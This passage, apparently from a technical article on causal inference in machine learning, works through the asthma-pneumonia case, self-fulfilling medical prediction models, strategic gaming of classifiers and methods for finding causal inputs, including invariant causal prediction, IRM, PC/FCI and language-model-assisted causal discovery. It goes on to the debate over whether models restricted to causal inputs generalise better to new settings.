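Suppose the original model gave asthma a weight of −0.3. The retrained model can give the disease count a weight of −0.3 and each of the other nine diseases a weight of +0.3. A patient with only diabetes then gets −0.3 + 0.3 = 0, and a patient with only asthma gets −0.3, as before. The fault is harder to see because asthma no longer appears in the model. If the developer deletes the count as well, wheezing and chronic lung disease may still act as weaker proxies for asthma.

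Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma term to zero without retraining, which leaves the other curves unchanged. But the model then predicts the same risk for a patient with asthma as for an otherwise identical patient without it, and that prediction is too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous at home.

They also suggest that an expert redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk, but it is hard to know by how much. Suppose a patient's other inputs imply a 10% risk of death. A weight of −0.3 for asthma lowers the prediction to 7.6%, while +0.2 raises it to 12% and +0.7 raises it to 18%. The expert can't use the records to choose between +0.2 and +0.7, because nobody in them was treated at home. Sending patients with asthma home to find out would be unethical, as Caruana points out. The edited model will probably also look less accurate on the test data, where patients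 with asthma did die less often.

The 1990s researchers had other options, but these had similar weaknesses. They could have left patients with asthma out of the training data, but then the model would have had no information about them. They could instead have labelled all of these patients as having died. The model would then have predicted a high risk for them, but its output would no longer have estimated their actual risk of death.

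### Accurate predictions that harm patients

If doctors had followed the asthma rule, patients classified as low-risk would have died at a high rate. Anyone monitoring the model's accuracy would have noticed, but only after the deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a worse situation, in which using a model harms patients and also makes its predictions look more accurate.

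Their hypothetical example is a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. It decides to keep treating those with the best chance of living another six months, and trains a model to predict this from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited most.

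The table adds invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with a slow-growing tumour.

| | Model's prediction | Survived when everyone had radiotherapy | Survived after the centre used the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct if the model predicts that only slow-tumour patients survive | – | 120 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
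| AUC | – | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. Accuracy rises because the centre's decision led to the poor outcomes that the model predicted for patients with fast-growing tumours.

Reading this model would not help much. It has one input, its only pattern agrees with medical knowledge, and tumour growth does shorten lives. The model therefore satisfies Google's advice on inputs, simplicity and causes, yet the centre treats the wrong patients. The centre needed to know how much radiotherapy changes each patient's survival, which the model doesn't estimate.

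Falling accuracy is no more reliable as a warning. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment, and doctors give the high-risk group a drug that cuts its heart attacks to 10. The two groups now have the same risk, so the model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.50, no better than guessing. If a hospital withdrew the model because of this drop, 20 more high-risk patients would have heart attacks.

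A related problem is that a calibration check can't distinguish harm from benefit. The cancer centre's model was calibrated at first, since 40% of patients with a prediction of 40% survived. Once the model was in use, only 20% did, so a check would show a change. But it would also show one in the heart attack example, where the model did good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its use, either nobody's treatment has changed or it has changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. If the cancer centre retrained its model on the new records, the model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. It would then be calibrated again, and the case for withholding radiotherapy would look even stronger.

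The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no input and a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations where the treatment helped on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues still found harmful uses that raised the AUC, in some cases by more than 0.1. This makes the problem plausible but doesn't show how often it happens in real hospitals. The paper mentions scores for small cell lung cancer meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment, a use that carries this risk.

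They recommend testing the model itself in a randomised trial. Some doctors get access to its predictions and others don't, and the researchers compare how the two groups' patients fare. Cooper and colleagues had also preferred randomised trials for checking whether patients predicted to survive could safely stay at home.

### When people change the inputs

So far, the people using the model have changed the outcome, but the people being assessed can also respond by changing their inputs. The parents who put napkins in their children's shoes at the roller coaster raise the measured height without making the lap bar fit any better.

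Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call this gaming and distinguish it from improvement, where people change the outcome as well as the prediction. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to get the job will also become more skilled. If the correlation exists only because skilled programmers like to contribute, the extra work will raise applicants' scores without making them more skilled.

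Suppose 100 of 200 applicants are skilled, and 80 skilled applicants and 20 unskilled ones have made at least 20 contributions. If a company interviews only applicants with at least that many, 80% of those it interviews will be skilled. If applicants learn the rule and everyone reaches 20 by correcting spelling mistakes, the figure falls to 50%.

Miller and colleagues assume that a person with inputs x chooses the change a that maximises

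f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the model's score and c is the cost of the change. The improvement that a model brings about is the average outcome after everyone has responded, minus the average before. To work it out, the company needs to know both what is cheap to change and what those changes do to the outcome.

Their main theorem is that designing good incentives requires causal knowledge. Suppose a procedure always finds a scoring rule that leads to improvement if one exists, and reports failure otherwise. The proof uses this procedure to discover causes. Take two quantities that have a direct causal link in an unknown direction, such as contributions and skill. The target is skill, and the problem is set up so that people can change only their contributions. If the procedure finds a rule that raises skill, contributions must cause skill. If it fails, skill must cause contributions.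 Repeating this for every link gives the direction of every arrow in the causal graph. Data from passive observation generally can't determine all these directions, so the procedure must rely on causal knowledge from some other source.

The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average. It implies that a company is unlikely to find good incentives without thinking about causes, though good incentives may still exist. Intuition is not always enough to find them. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality may not raise productivity, even though it sounds like a good way to do so.

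Using only causal inputs doesn't fully solve the problem, and it isn't always necessary. A score on a coding test is an effect of skill, but if practising programming is the easiest way to raise it, applicants will become more skilled. If buying the answers is easier, they will game the test instead. Miller and colleagues prove that a model can lead people to improve even when it uses no causal inputs.

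*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that it is sometimes meaningless to call an observed input causal or non-causal. People can often change the input only through something unobserved, such as how much they study or whether they cheat, and either can produce the same rise in a test score.

Interpretability also makes gaming easier, because people can see from a short public score exactly what to change. A company can keep its formula secret, but then applicants willing to improve don't know what to work on.

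## How can you tell which inputs are causes?

The software company that screens programmers needs to know whether contributing to open source makes people more skilled, but it can't tell from its records. In the example above, 80 of the 100 applicants with at least 20 contributions were skilled, compared with 20 of the 100 with fewer. If contributing explains the whole difference, getting everyone to contribute would raise the number of skilled applicants from 100 to 160. If skill is what leads people to contribute, the number would stay at 100. Both explanations fit the records equally well, so more records of the same kind would not help the company choose between them.

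*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) calls two such accounts observationally equivalent. To choose between them, a developer needs either different data or an assumption. The options, roughly from strongest to weakest, are a randomised experiment, a causal graph from experts, a comparison of several environments, and an algorithm that looks for causes in a single dataset.

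### Randomised experiments

P(flu | do(vaccinate)) is the share of people who would catch flu if we vaccinated everyone. This can differ from P(flu | vaccinated), the share among people who happen to be vaccinated, because those people may differ from the rest of the population. In the flu table, most of them are old. If a coin toss decides who gets the vaccine, the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups have about the same mix of ages and everything else, including things nobody measured. The two probabilities are then equal, apart from chance differences.

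The comparison still assumes that treating one person doesn't affect another. Vaccination breaks this assumption, since a vaccinated pupil is less likely to infect classmates. If researchers vaccinate a random half of a class, the other half benefits too, so the trial understates what vaccinating everyone would achieve.

The main limitation of experiments is that they are often too expensive, impractical or unethical. Nobody can assign people an age, and a hospital can't send asthma patients home at random. But the software company could run an experiment by paying a random half of its trainees to spend time on open-source projects and testing everyone's programming a year later.

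### Causal graphs from experts

Without an experiment, the next best option is usually to ask people who know the subject to draw the causal graph. If the graph shows that age is the only confounder, an analyst can estimate the vaccine's effect from ordinary records with a formula called the backdoor adjustment:

P(flu | do(vaccinate)) = the sum, over age groups, of P(flu | vaccinated, age) × P(age)

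Half the people in the flu table are old, so the risk with the vaccine is 12% × ½ + 2% × ½ = 7%. Without the vaccine, it is 20% × ½ + 4% × ½ = 12%. The vaccine therefore cuts the risk from 12% to 7%, although it looks harmful in the raw figures.

The formula works only if every age group includes both vaccinated and unvaccinated people. A roller coaster's injury records don't meet this condition, because operators turn away all children below the height limit. The graph must also include every confounder. Suppose cautious people are more likely to get vaccinated and also avoid crowds, but nobody recorded caution. The vaccine's estimated effect would then include the benefit of caution. Stith and colleagues point out that the assumption that no confounder is missing can't be tested in practice.

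Experts can also leave out an arrow by mistake. A missing arrow is a strong claim because it means that one quantity has no direct effect on another, and experts can easily make that claim just by not thinking about the pair. For some problems, nobody can draw a useful graph. *causality for machine learning from graphs to invariance*, a page on researcher Léon Bottou's website, gives the example of how single pixels relate to what a picture shows.

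### Why the best predictors include more than causes

A causal graph also shows which inputs are worth having for prediction. The Markov blanket of a target consists of its parents, its children (the quantities it directly affects) and the children's other parents. Once a model has the whole blanket, no other input in the graph adds anything:

P(target | all inputs) = P(target | Markov blanket)

The children's other parents also help, though the reason is less obvious than for parents and children. Suppose a model diagnoses flu. Flu and tooth infections each affect 10% of people, independently, and both always cause a fever, which has no other causes. On its own, knowing whether someone has a tooth infection doesn't help to predict flu. But 19% of people have a fever, so a person with a fever has a 10/19 = 53% chance of flu. If that person also has a tooth infection, the chance falls back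 to 10%, because the infection already explains the fever. Without a tooth infection, it rises to 100%.

For the 90% of people without a tooth infection, these two inputs are enough to tell whether someone has flu, although neither causes it. Age and vaccination are causes, but a doctor who knew only those could only estimate a risk between 2% and 20%. A method that selects inputs by predictive value, such as the lasso, will therefore tend to keep the target's effects, and other causes of those effects, alongside the target's own causes.

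The term "causal feature" can be confusing because it doesn't always mean a cause. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) defines causal feature selection as finding the Markov blanket, and calls everything in the blanket a causal feature. By that definition, fever is a causal feature of flu, even though it is an effect. A developer who uses software for "causal feature selection" should check whether it returns only the parents or the whole blanket.

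### Invariant causal prediction

Data from several environments can help to separate causes from effects. If nobody interferes with the target itself, its relationship to its direct causes should stay the same when other things change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a method:

1. Take every possible subset of the inputs, including the empty one.
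2. For each subset, fit a model of the target and test whether the relationship is the same in every environment. For a linear model, this means the same weights and the same distribution of errors.
3. Reject the subsets that fail the test.
4. Return only the inputs that appear in every remaining subset.

Suppose an ice-cream company wants to predict daily sales in two towns. Its inputs are the temperature, which affects sales, and the number of wrappers in the street bins, which sales affect. Each quantity is a difference from its average, on a convenient scale, and the true relationships are

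sales = temperature + noise

wrappers = sales + noise

where both noises have a variance of 1. The towns differ only in their weather. The temperature has a variance of 1 in the steady town and 4 in the changeable one. With unlimited data, the best linear models are as follows.

| Inputs | Steady town | Changeable town | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error variance 2 | Error variance 5 | No |
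| Temperature | 1 × temperature, error variance 1 | 1 × temperature, error variance 1 | Yes |
| Wrappers | 0.67 × wrappers, error variance 0.67 | 0.83 × wrappers, error variance 0.83 | No |
| Both | 0.5 × temperature + 0.5 × wrappers, error variance 0.5 | 0.5 × temperature + 0.5 × wrappers, error variance 0.5 | Yes |

Two subsets pass, and temperature is the only input they share, so the method correctly returns temperature alone. This last step is essential because the model with both inputs has the smallest error and is just as stable across these two towns, but it would predict badly in a town where street cleaners empty the bins at noon.

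Peters and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold and each test has a 5% error rate, the method returns a false cause at most 5% of the time. The true set of causes has the same relationship to the target everywhere, so the test wrongly rejects that set at most 5% of the time. Whenever the test accepts it, the final overlap can't include a false cause.

### Why the method may return nothing

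This guarantee covers only false causes. The method can miss real ones, and it often returns no inputs at all.

One reason is that the environments are too similar. If both towns had the same weather, sales would have the same distribution in both, and even the empty subset would pass. That subset contains no inputs, so the overlap would be empty. The same happens when there is too little data to detect a real difference between the towns.

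Duplicate inputs can also leave the overlap empty. If the company has two thermometers that give nearly identical readings, the tests will probably accept each of them alone, and those two subsets have no input in common.

A third possibility is that something acts directly on the target. If a rival's occasional discounts make sales less predictable in one town, the errors will have a different variance there and every subset will fail. A developer who gets an empty answer should check which subsets were accepted. If the empty subset passed, more varied environments might help, but if no subset passed, an assumption is wrong.

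Peters and colleagues show that, under some conditions, if some causes are unmeasured, the method may return an indirect cause instead of a direct one, but still not an effect. More varied environments generally help. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, the method will find all the direct causes if there is a suitable separate intervention on every input, but few developers have such data.

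Peters and colleagues tested the method on measurements of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment was 160 samples of normal yeast, and the other was strains that each had one gene deleted. The method looked for genes that affect the activity of other genes, and the researchers checked its answers against deletions they had held back. They could check only eight of its answers, and six were right. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time, and each of the other methods they compared got one or two of its top eight answers right. Eight is a small sample, though, and when the researchers accepted models that fitted less well, 9 of 21 answers were right.

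A developer with a single dataset can sometimes create environments by splitting it. Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 American school pupils, to find out what affects whether someone gets a university degree. They compared pupils who lived less than 10 miles from a four-year college with those who lived farther away. The 13 inputs have 8,192 subsets, and 1,565 of them passed. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a degree had a clear effect.

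The quantity used for such a split must not be an effect of the target. When the target is a degree, the data can be split by a pupil's distance to a college while at school, which comes before the degree, but not by income at age 40, which a degree can raise. As with best-subset search, there can also be too many subsets to test in practice. For the yeast data, the researchers narrowed the candidates to ten genes for each target, then tested subsets of at most three.

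### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction needs inputs that could plausibly be causes, which pixels are not. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network learns to use the background and misclassifies a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow.

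Their method, IRM, trains a network to compute its own features, Φ, from the raw input. A final step, w, turns those features into a prediction. The objective is to

minimise the sum of R_e(w ∘ Φ) over all environments e, subject to w being the best final step for Φ in every environment

where R_e is the error in environment e and w ∘ Φ means computing the features and then applying w. This is hard to solve directly, so the practical version lets Φ make the whole prediction and minimises

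Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here w is a number that multiplies the prediction. If making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in some environment, the slope is not zero and the penalty is positive. For example, a model that predicts sales as 0.75 × wrappers predicts too large a change in the steady town, where the best weight is 0.67, and too small a change in the other town, where it is 0.83. The temperature model has the right weight in both towns, so its penalty is zero.

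IRM can work where invariant causal prediction returns no inputs, because it doesn't require the errors to have the same variance in every environment. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the noise in the target has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so invariant causal prediction would reject every subset of inputs. When the model uses only the cause, the best weight on it is 1 in both environments. When the model also uses the effect, the best weight on the effect is 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other, so IRM favors dropping the effect.

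But IRM has no step like taking the overlap of accepted subsets. In the ice-cream example, it would select the model with both inputs, because that model is stable across the two towns and has the smallest error. IRM can discard a correlation only if it varies between the training environments.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a linear setting, IRM finds the right model only if there are more environments than features whose link to the target varies. A problem with 50 such features would need at least 51 environments. With fewer, a model that uses only the unreliable features can have a lower training error than the right one. The paper also proves that, in the non-linear case, a model can nearly satisfy the objective and look right on the training environments, yet behave like an ordinary model on sufficiently different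 ones, which is what IRM was meant to prevent.

The practical version has another weakness, because a model can have the right overall multiplier without relying on a stable relationship. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* with two yes-or-no inputs. The first agrees with the target 90% of the time in every environment. The second agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training gives a test loss of 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a model that uses only the stable input. Training with the penalty for nonzero slopes gives a model that relies on the unstable input even more than the ordinary one does, and its test loss is 0.38. The method works as intended with different percentages, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which case applies.

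Researchers are still working on variants. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, which uses additional information about each case to work out the environments when nobody has labelled them.

### Discovering causes in a single dataset

When there is only one environment, an algorithm can still use patterns of independence. The PC algorithm starts with a line between every pair of quantities, then removes the line between any two that are independent, or that become independent when some of the others are held fixed. For example, if age affects flu only through immune strength, people with the same immune strength have the same risk at any age, so the algorithm removes the line between age and flu.

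The algorithm then tries to turn the remaining lines into arrows, but it can usually direct only some of them. The chain age → immune strength → flu produces the same pattern of independence as the reversed chain, so the data alone can't show which is right. The algorithm can direct the arrows when two independent causes share an effect. For example, flu and tooth infections are independent in the population but not among people with a fever, which lets the algorithm point both arrows at fever.

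PC assumes that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow, a condition called faithfulness. This assumption fails if two effects cancel out. For example, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous but also leads to better care. If the two effects were equally strong, asthma would look irrelevant to survival. Small samples cause similar mistakes, since a test may miss a weak dependence and the algorithm will then remove a line that should stay.

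PC also assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders. If nobody recorded age, reading glasses would still correlate with flu and PC would keep a line between them. The FCI algorithm drops this assumption and uses different marks at the ends of its lines to show what it could establish. Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, explain three of them:

- An ordinary arrow from an input to the target (→) means that the input is a cause, directly or through other quantities.
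- An arrow with a circle at the input's end (o→) means that the input is not an effect of the target and may be a cause, but an unmeasured confounder may be involved.
- An arrow with a head at each end (↔) means that neither causes the other and an unmeasured confounder affects both.

Bhasker and colleagues prefer FCI for medical data, where unmeasured confounders are common. They keep inputs with any of these marks as "robust predictors", including those with the double-headed arrow, which they treat as stand-ins for the missing confounder. That may help prediction, but it is less strict than Google's advice to learn causes. FCI still relies on faithfulness and the same error-prone tests, and because it is more conservative, it marks many inputs with a circle.

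### Do language models help?

Language models have trained on much of the literature that an expert would consult, so developers can ask them to propose a causal graph. Recent papers disagree about how far to trust the answer. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that a language model should not decide what goes into the graph. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) uses statistical tests to decide which quantities to connect and lets the language model suggest only which way an arrow points. That suggestion can be rejected if the data contradict it.

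That restriction is needed because language models can invent links that sound plausible, and because many of the graphs that researchers use as tests are on the web, so a model may have memorised them. A high score on a well-known graph is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on a new problem. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* addresses this by generating new graphs at random from a database of causal claims, and *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) also calls for new tests. Memorisation matters less to a developer working on a well-studied disease, who may want the model to recall what is already in textbooks.

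*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 recent language models as data analysts. Each problem had a dataset and an invented story about what affected what. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, while soil permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both irrigation and erosion. All 12 models recovered the causal graphs implied by the stories almost perfectly.

They were worse at deciding what they could conclude from the graphs. Their most common reasoning error was claiming that the data could establish an effect when the graph didn't support this. On one exam, pass rates for questions with a definite answer, including those where the right answer was to decline, ranged from 59% for Gemma 4 26B to 96% for GPT-6 Astra. Even models that correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

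The stories implied the graphs, so this is evidence that language models can read a causal description, not that they can discover an unknown cause. It suggests using them to turn experts' notes into a draft graph and propose confounders the experts may have missed. Ordinary software is safer for deciding whether the graph identifies an effect. Leban and colleagues used one such program, DoWhy, to work out many of their own correct answers.

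### Labelling each input

None of these methods is reliable enough to use alone, but together they can support a written judgement about each input. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the target, the moment of prediction and the full list of inputs, because whether an input is a direct cause depends on what else is on the list.
2. Mark as effects any inputs that the target can change. Dates help, but an early measurement can still be an effect if the disease had already begun.
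3. Look for randomised experiments on the remaining inputs.
4. Ask two experts separately whether the target would change if somebody changed only that input, and what else might affect both. Record any disagreement.
5. If there are several environments, run invariant causal prediction. If there is only one, run FCI. Treat the result as a reason to revisit the experts' answers, not to replace them.
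6. Give each input one of four labels: cause, possible cause, effect or proxy. If the evidence conflicts, use "possible cause".
7. Next to the label, write the best evidence for it and the most likely way it could be wrong.

For a model that predicts in autumn who will catch flu that winter, the record might look like this. The entries are illustrative.

| Input | Label | Best evidence | Main doubt |
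|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Cause | Randomised trials | The effect may be weaker if the vaccine matches this year's virus poorly |
| Age | Cause | Experts agree that immunity weakens in old age | It may have no direct effect once immune strength is an input |
| Crowded home | Possible cause | Both experts expect it, and the link is similar in two cities | Poverty may affect both housing and health |
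| Reading glasses | Proxy | The link disappears among people of the same age | None worth pursuing |
| Cough medicine bought in January | Effect | People buy it because they are ill | Some buyers have a cold, and the purchase comes too late for an autumn prediction |

A child's other parent, such as the tooth infection, doesn't fit neatly under any of the four labels. It is useful only alongside the effect it helps to interpret, so the developer can label it a proxy, name that effect in the notes, and drop the two together.

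The notes should also say whether a cause affects the outcome through a decision that the model might change. Asthma would be labeled a cause in the pneumonia data, but part of its effect came from intensive care. A hospital that read only the label could still send patients with asthma home.

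## Do models built on causes work better in new settings?

In a large test on real data, models restricted to causes were less accurate in new settings than models that used every input. A developer who has labelled each input might keep only the causes because they should still work when conditions change, as height does when a ride opens in a country with shorter children. A theorem supports this reasoning under certain conditions.

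### A guarantee about the worst case

The theorem has three conditions:

- The inputs include every causal parent of the target.
- The mechanism, meaning the way the parents and some independent noise produce the target, is the same in every environment.
- The inputs themselves can change in any way and by any amount.

Under these conditions, the model that predicts the target from its parents, using their true effects, has the lowest worst-case error. In symbols, it is the model f that minimises

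the maximum, over all environments e, of E_e[(target − f(inputs))²]

where E_e means the average in environment e.

The ice-cream example shows why. In it, temperature affects sales, and sales affect the number of wrappers in the bins. The model that uses only temperature has a mean squared error of 1 in every town. The model 0.5 × temperature + 0.5 × wrappers has an error of 0.5 when nobody removes wrappers. If street cleaners remove k wrappers before the count, its predictions fall by k/2 and its error rises to 0.5 + k²/4. Since k can be any size, the error has no upper limit. The same is true of any model that gives weight to wrappers.

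This guarantee doesn't cover the typical case. Suppose the company opens in ten new towns, and the cleaners remove 4 wrappers (on the example's scale) in one of them and none in the others. The model with both inputs has an error of 4.5 in that town and 0.5 in each of the other nine, for an average of 0.9. It is far worse than the temperature model in the first town, better in the other nine, and slightly better on average. An ice-cream company would probably choose the model with both inputs, but a hospital might not if it could not accept a disastrous error at any one site.

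### Sixteen prediction tasks

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested the idea on 16 datasets from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had a yes-or-no target and a setting that the researchers kept out of training, such as a region, a group of schools or a type of insurance.

They sorted the inputs by hand, using published research and advice from a doctor. They counted an input as causal only if it almost certainly affected the target and it was hard to argue that the target affected it. A wider list of "arguably causal" inputs added those that the target might also affect and those that were plausible but uncertain causes. They labelled clear effects of the target "anti-causal".

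For diabetes, the causal inputs were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The wider list added obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol and others, which were left off the causal list because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. The anti-causal inputs included high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke, which diabetes makes more likely, and health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to buy.

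For each list of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 to 23 kinds of model, including XGBoost, several neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They also trained causal methods such as IRM where there were enough environments. They tuned every model on data from the original setting only. The main results come from 42,000 trained models.

The table describes four of the tasks. Nastl and Hardt plot their accuracies instead of listing them, so the last column gives the approximate range for the new setting, read from their charts. The range includes the accuracy of a model that always predicts the more common outcome.

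| Target | What differs in the new setting | All inputs | Causal | Causal or arguably causal | Range of accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Region (New England) | 23 | 4 | 15 | Roughly 20 points |
| Unemployment | Education (no high-school diploma) | 26 | 11 | 21 | 1 to 2 points |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 4 | 17 | About 1 point |
| Death in hospital | Insurance (Medicare) | 7,491 | 5 | 1,445 | 2 to 4 points |

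In all 16 tasks, models that used every input had the highest accuracy in both the original and the new setting, within the margin of error. Models that used the wider causal list came next, and models that used only the near-certain causes came last. In seven tasks, the near-certain causes were so uninformative that the models essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

A less accurate model could still be more stable, so Nastl and Hardt also measured how much accuracy each model lost in the new setting. In seven tasks, the models with all inputs lost significantly less than the causal ones. The causal model lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital. It had learned almost nothing beyond predicting the more common outcome, so it had little accuracy to lose.

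In all five tasks that had anti-causal inputs (effects of the outcome being predicted), adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new setting. On their own, these inputs predicted no better than a constant in the original setting and sometimes did extremely badly in the new one.

On the eight tasks with enough environments to run the causal methods, none of them did better than an ordinary model trained on the wider causal list. The PC algorithm found causes in only 4 of the 14 tasks where the researchers ran it, and some were implausible, such as high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes.

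### How much the sixteen tasks can show

Nastl and Hardt may have mislabelled some inputs, so they repeated the comparison after removing each causal input in turn. They also tried 500 random lists of inputs for each of 14 tasks. These lists rarely beat the full one, and only on a task about whether a pupil would answer a question correctly in an online learning program. Leaving out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, made the models more accurate at new schools, even though the skill is almost certainly a cause of getting the answer right. The mix of skills differed greatly between schools.

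In some tasks, no list of inputs could improve predictions much. For diabetes, the full list was only about one percentage point more accurate than a constant prediction. On balanced accuracy, where a constant prediction scores 50%, every model scored below 60% in the new setting. Income and voting, with ranges of 20 points or more, are stronger evidence.

The comparison also varies both the type and the number of inputs. For income, it tested four causes against all 23 inputs, so part of the larger model's advantage may come from having more information. The results don't show whether four causes or the four best predictors would do better in a new region, which a developer who needs a short list to keep the model readable would want to know.

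### Were the causes stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the tasks don't meet the theorem's conditions. For three tasks with the largest gaps between the causal and full models (income, public health insurance and voting), they examined how much each input's relationship with the target changed between settings. Several inputs labelled causal showed the largest changes, including race and place of birth for income, and age for health insurance. Many non-causal inputs showed hardly any change.

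If the relationship between an input and the outcome changes between settings, either the input isn't a cause or something unmeasured is involved. For example, people born in the same country may earn more in one region than another because those who settled in the higher-earning region had more schooling. Place of birth would then predict income differently in the two regions, even if its direct effect were the same.

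Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case that favors the causal model. Their equation is

target = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise

where x is the causal input, r is a set of inputs they call non-causal, and b holds the weights on r. They trained the models with s = 1 and tested them with s = −1, which reverses the relationship between r and the target. The causal model then did better than the model with all inputs.

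For example, suppose a and b equal 1, there is a single input r, and both inputs and the noise are independent with a variance of 1. When s changes from 1 to −1, the full model's error rises from 1 to 5, while the causal model's error stays at 2.

This example shows what can happen if a relationship reverses, but not how often relationships reverse. It is also slightly odd, because the equation calculates the target directly from r, so r looks like a cause whose effect has changed. If the effect of x had reversed instead, the causal model would have failed too.

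Both sides accept the theorem, but Nastl and Hardt question whether its conditions are realistic. They add that social scientists rarely expect an effect to be the same everywhere. For example, smaller classes seem to have helped pupils in Tennessee much more than in California.

Machlanski and colleagues object that Nastl and Hardt didn't check whether inputs were stable before using them. But Nastl and Hardt did run invariant causal prediction, which checks this, on the six tasks with suitable data. In four, no set of inputs passed. In a fifth, the method found no causes, and for unemployment it chose two inputs, one of which was whether the person had worked last week. A stability check would therefore have left little to build a model from. The test may have been too strict, though. For income, it used about 121,000 cases, enough to reject a set of inputs over a difference too small to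 matter in practice.

Nastl and Hardt suggest why using all available inputs might work. Suppose two regions contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in both. The best possible model for one region is then also the best for the other. Adding inputs can bring the regions closer to meeting the second condition, because fewer relevant differences between people go unrecorded.

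### Proxies for causes that nobody measured

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, explain the advantage of non-causal inputs by looking at what happens when some causes are missing from the data. Their example has a target Y, two causes C₁ and C₂, and a further input X:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

The causes and both noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 1. Nobody has measured C₁. For instance, Y might be a pupil's exam mark, C₁ the pupil's ability, C₂ hours of tutoring and X attendance at a chess club. Able pupils go to the club more often, and pupils with a lot of tutoring have less time for it. Playing chess doesn't affect the mark.

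A model that uses only tutoring predicts Y as C₂. It misses ability and the noise in the mark, so its mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. A model with both inputs can do better, because C₂ + X equals ability plus noise. Half of that sum is the best estimate of ability, which gives the prediction

C₂ + ½(C₂ + X) = 1.5 × C₂ + 0.5 × X

The remaining error is half of C₁, minus half of the noise in X, plus the noise in Y. Its variance is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5.

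Now suppose the club starts serving pizza and pupils come for all sorts of reasons, which adds noise of variance v to X. The error of the model with both inputs rises to 1.5 + v/4, while the error of the tutoring model stays at 2. Including the proxy therefore increases the error once v exceeds 2. Other changes have different effects, as the table shows.

| Change in the new setting | Error with tutoring only | Error with tutoring and chess |
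|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Tutoring hours vary more | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average ability is 2 higher | 6 | 2.5 |
| Chess attendance has extra noise of variance 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

These values are exact for a model that keeps the weights above. In their simulations, Zuo and Wang fit the weights to pooled data from many environments, so the proxy starts to do harm at a different point.

The third row is the strongest evidence against the advice to use only causes. When average ability rises, the causal model's error triples, even though tutoring is a true cause of marks and the way marks arise hasn't changed. The proxy picks up half of the rise in ability, which limits the error of the model that includes it. The theorem doesn't apply here because the inputs don't include every direct cause of marks, and real datasets rarely include every direct cause of an outcome.

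However, adding the proxy makes the weights harder to interpret. In this example, an extra hour of tutoring raises the mark by 1, but its weight in the better model is 1.5. A school that read the weight as the effect of tutoring would overestimate the benefit by 50%.

### Giving a proxy less weight

A developer doesn't have to choose between keeping a proxy at full weight and dropping it. Anchor regression, a method by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, reduces the weight of inputs whose relationship with the target shifts between environments. An anchor is an outside quantity that is linked to these shifts, such as the town or the day. If the anchors are simply labels for the environments, and each environment has the same number of cases, the method chooses the weights that minimise

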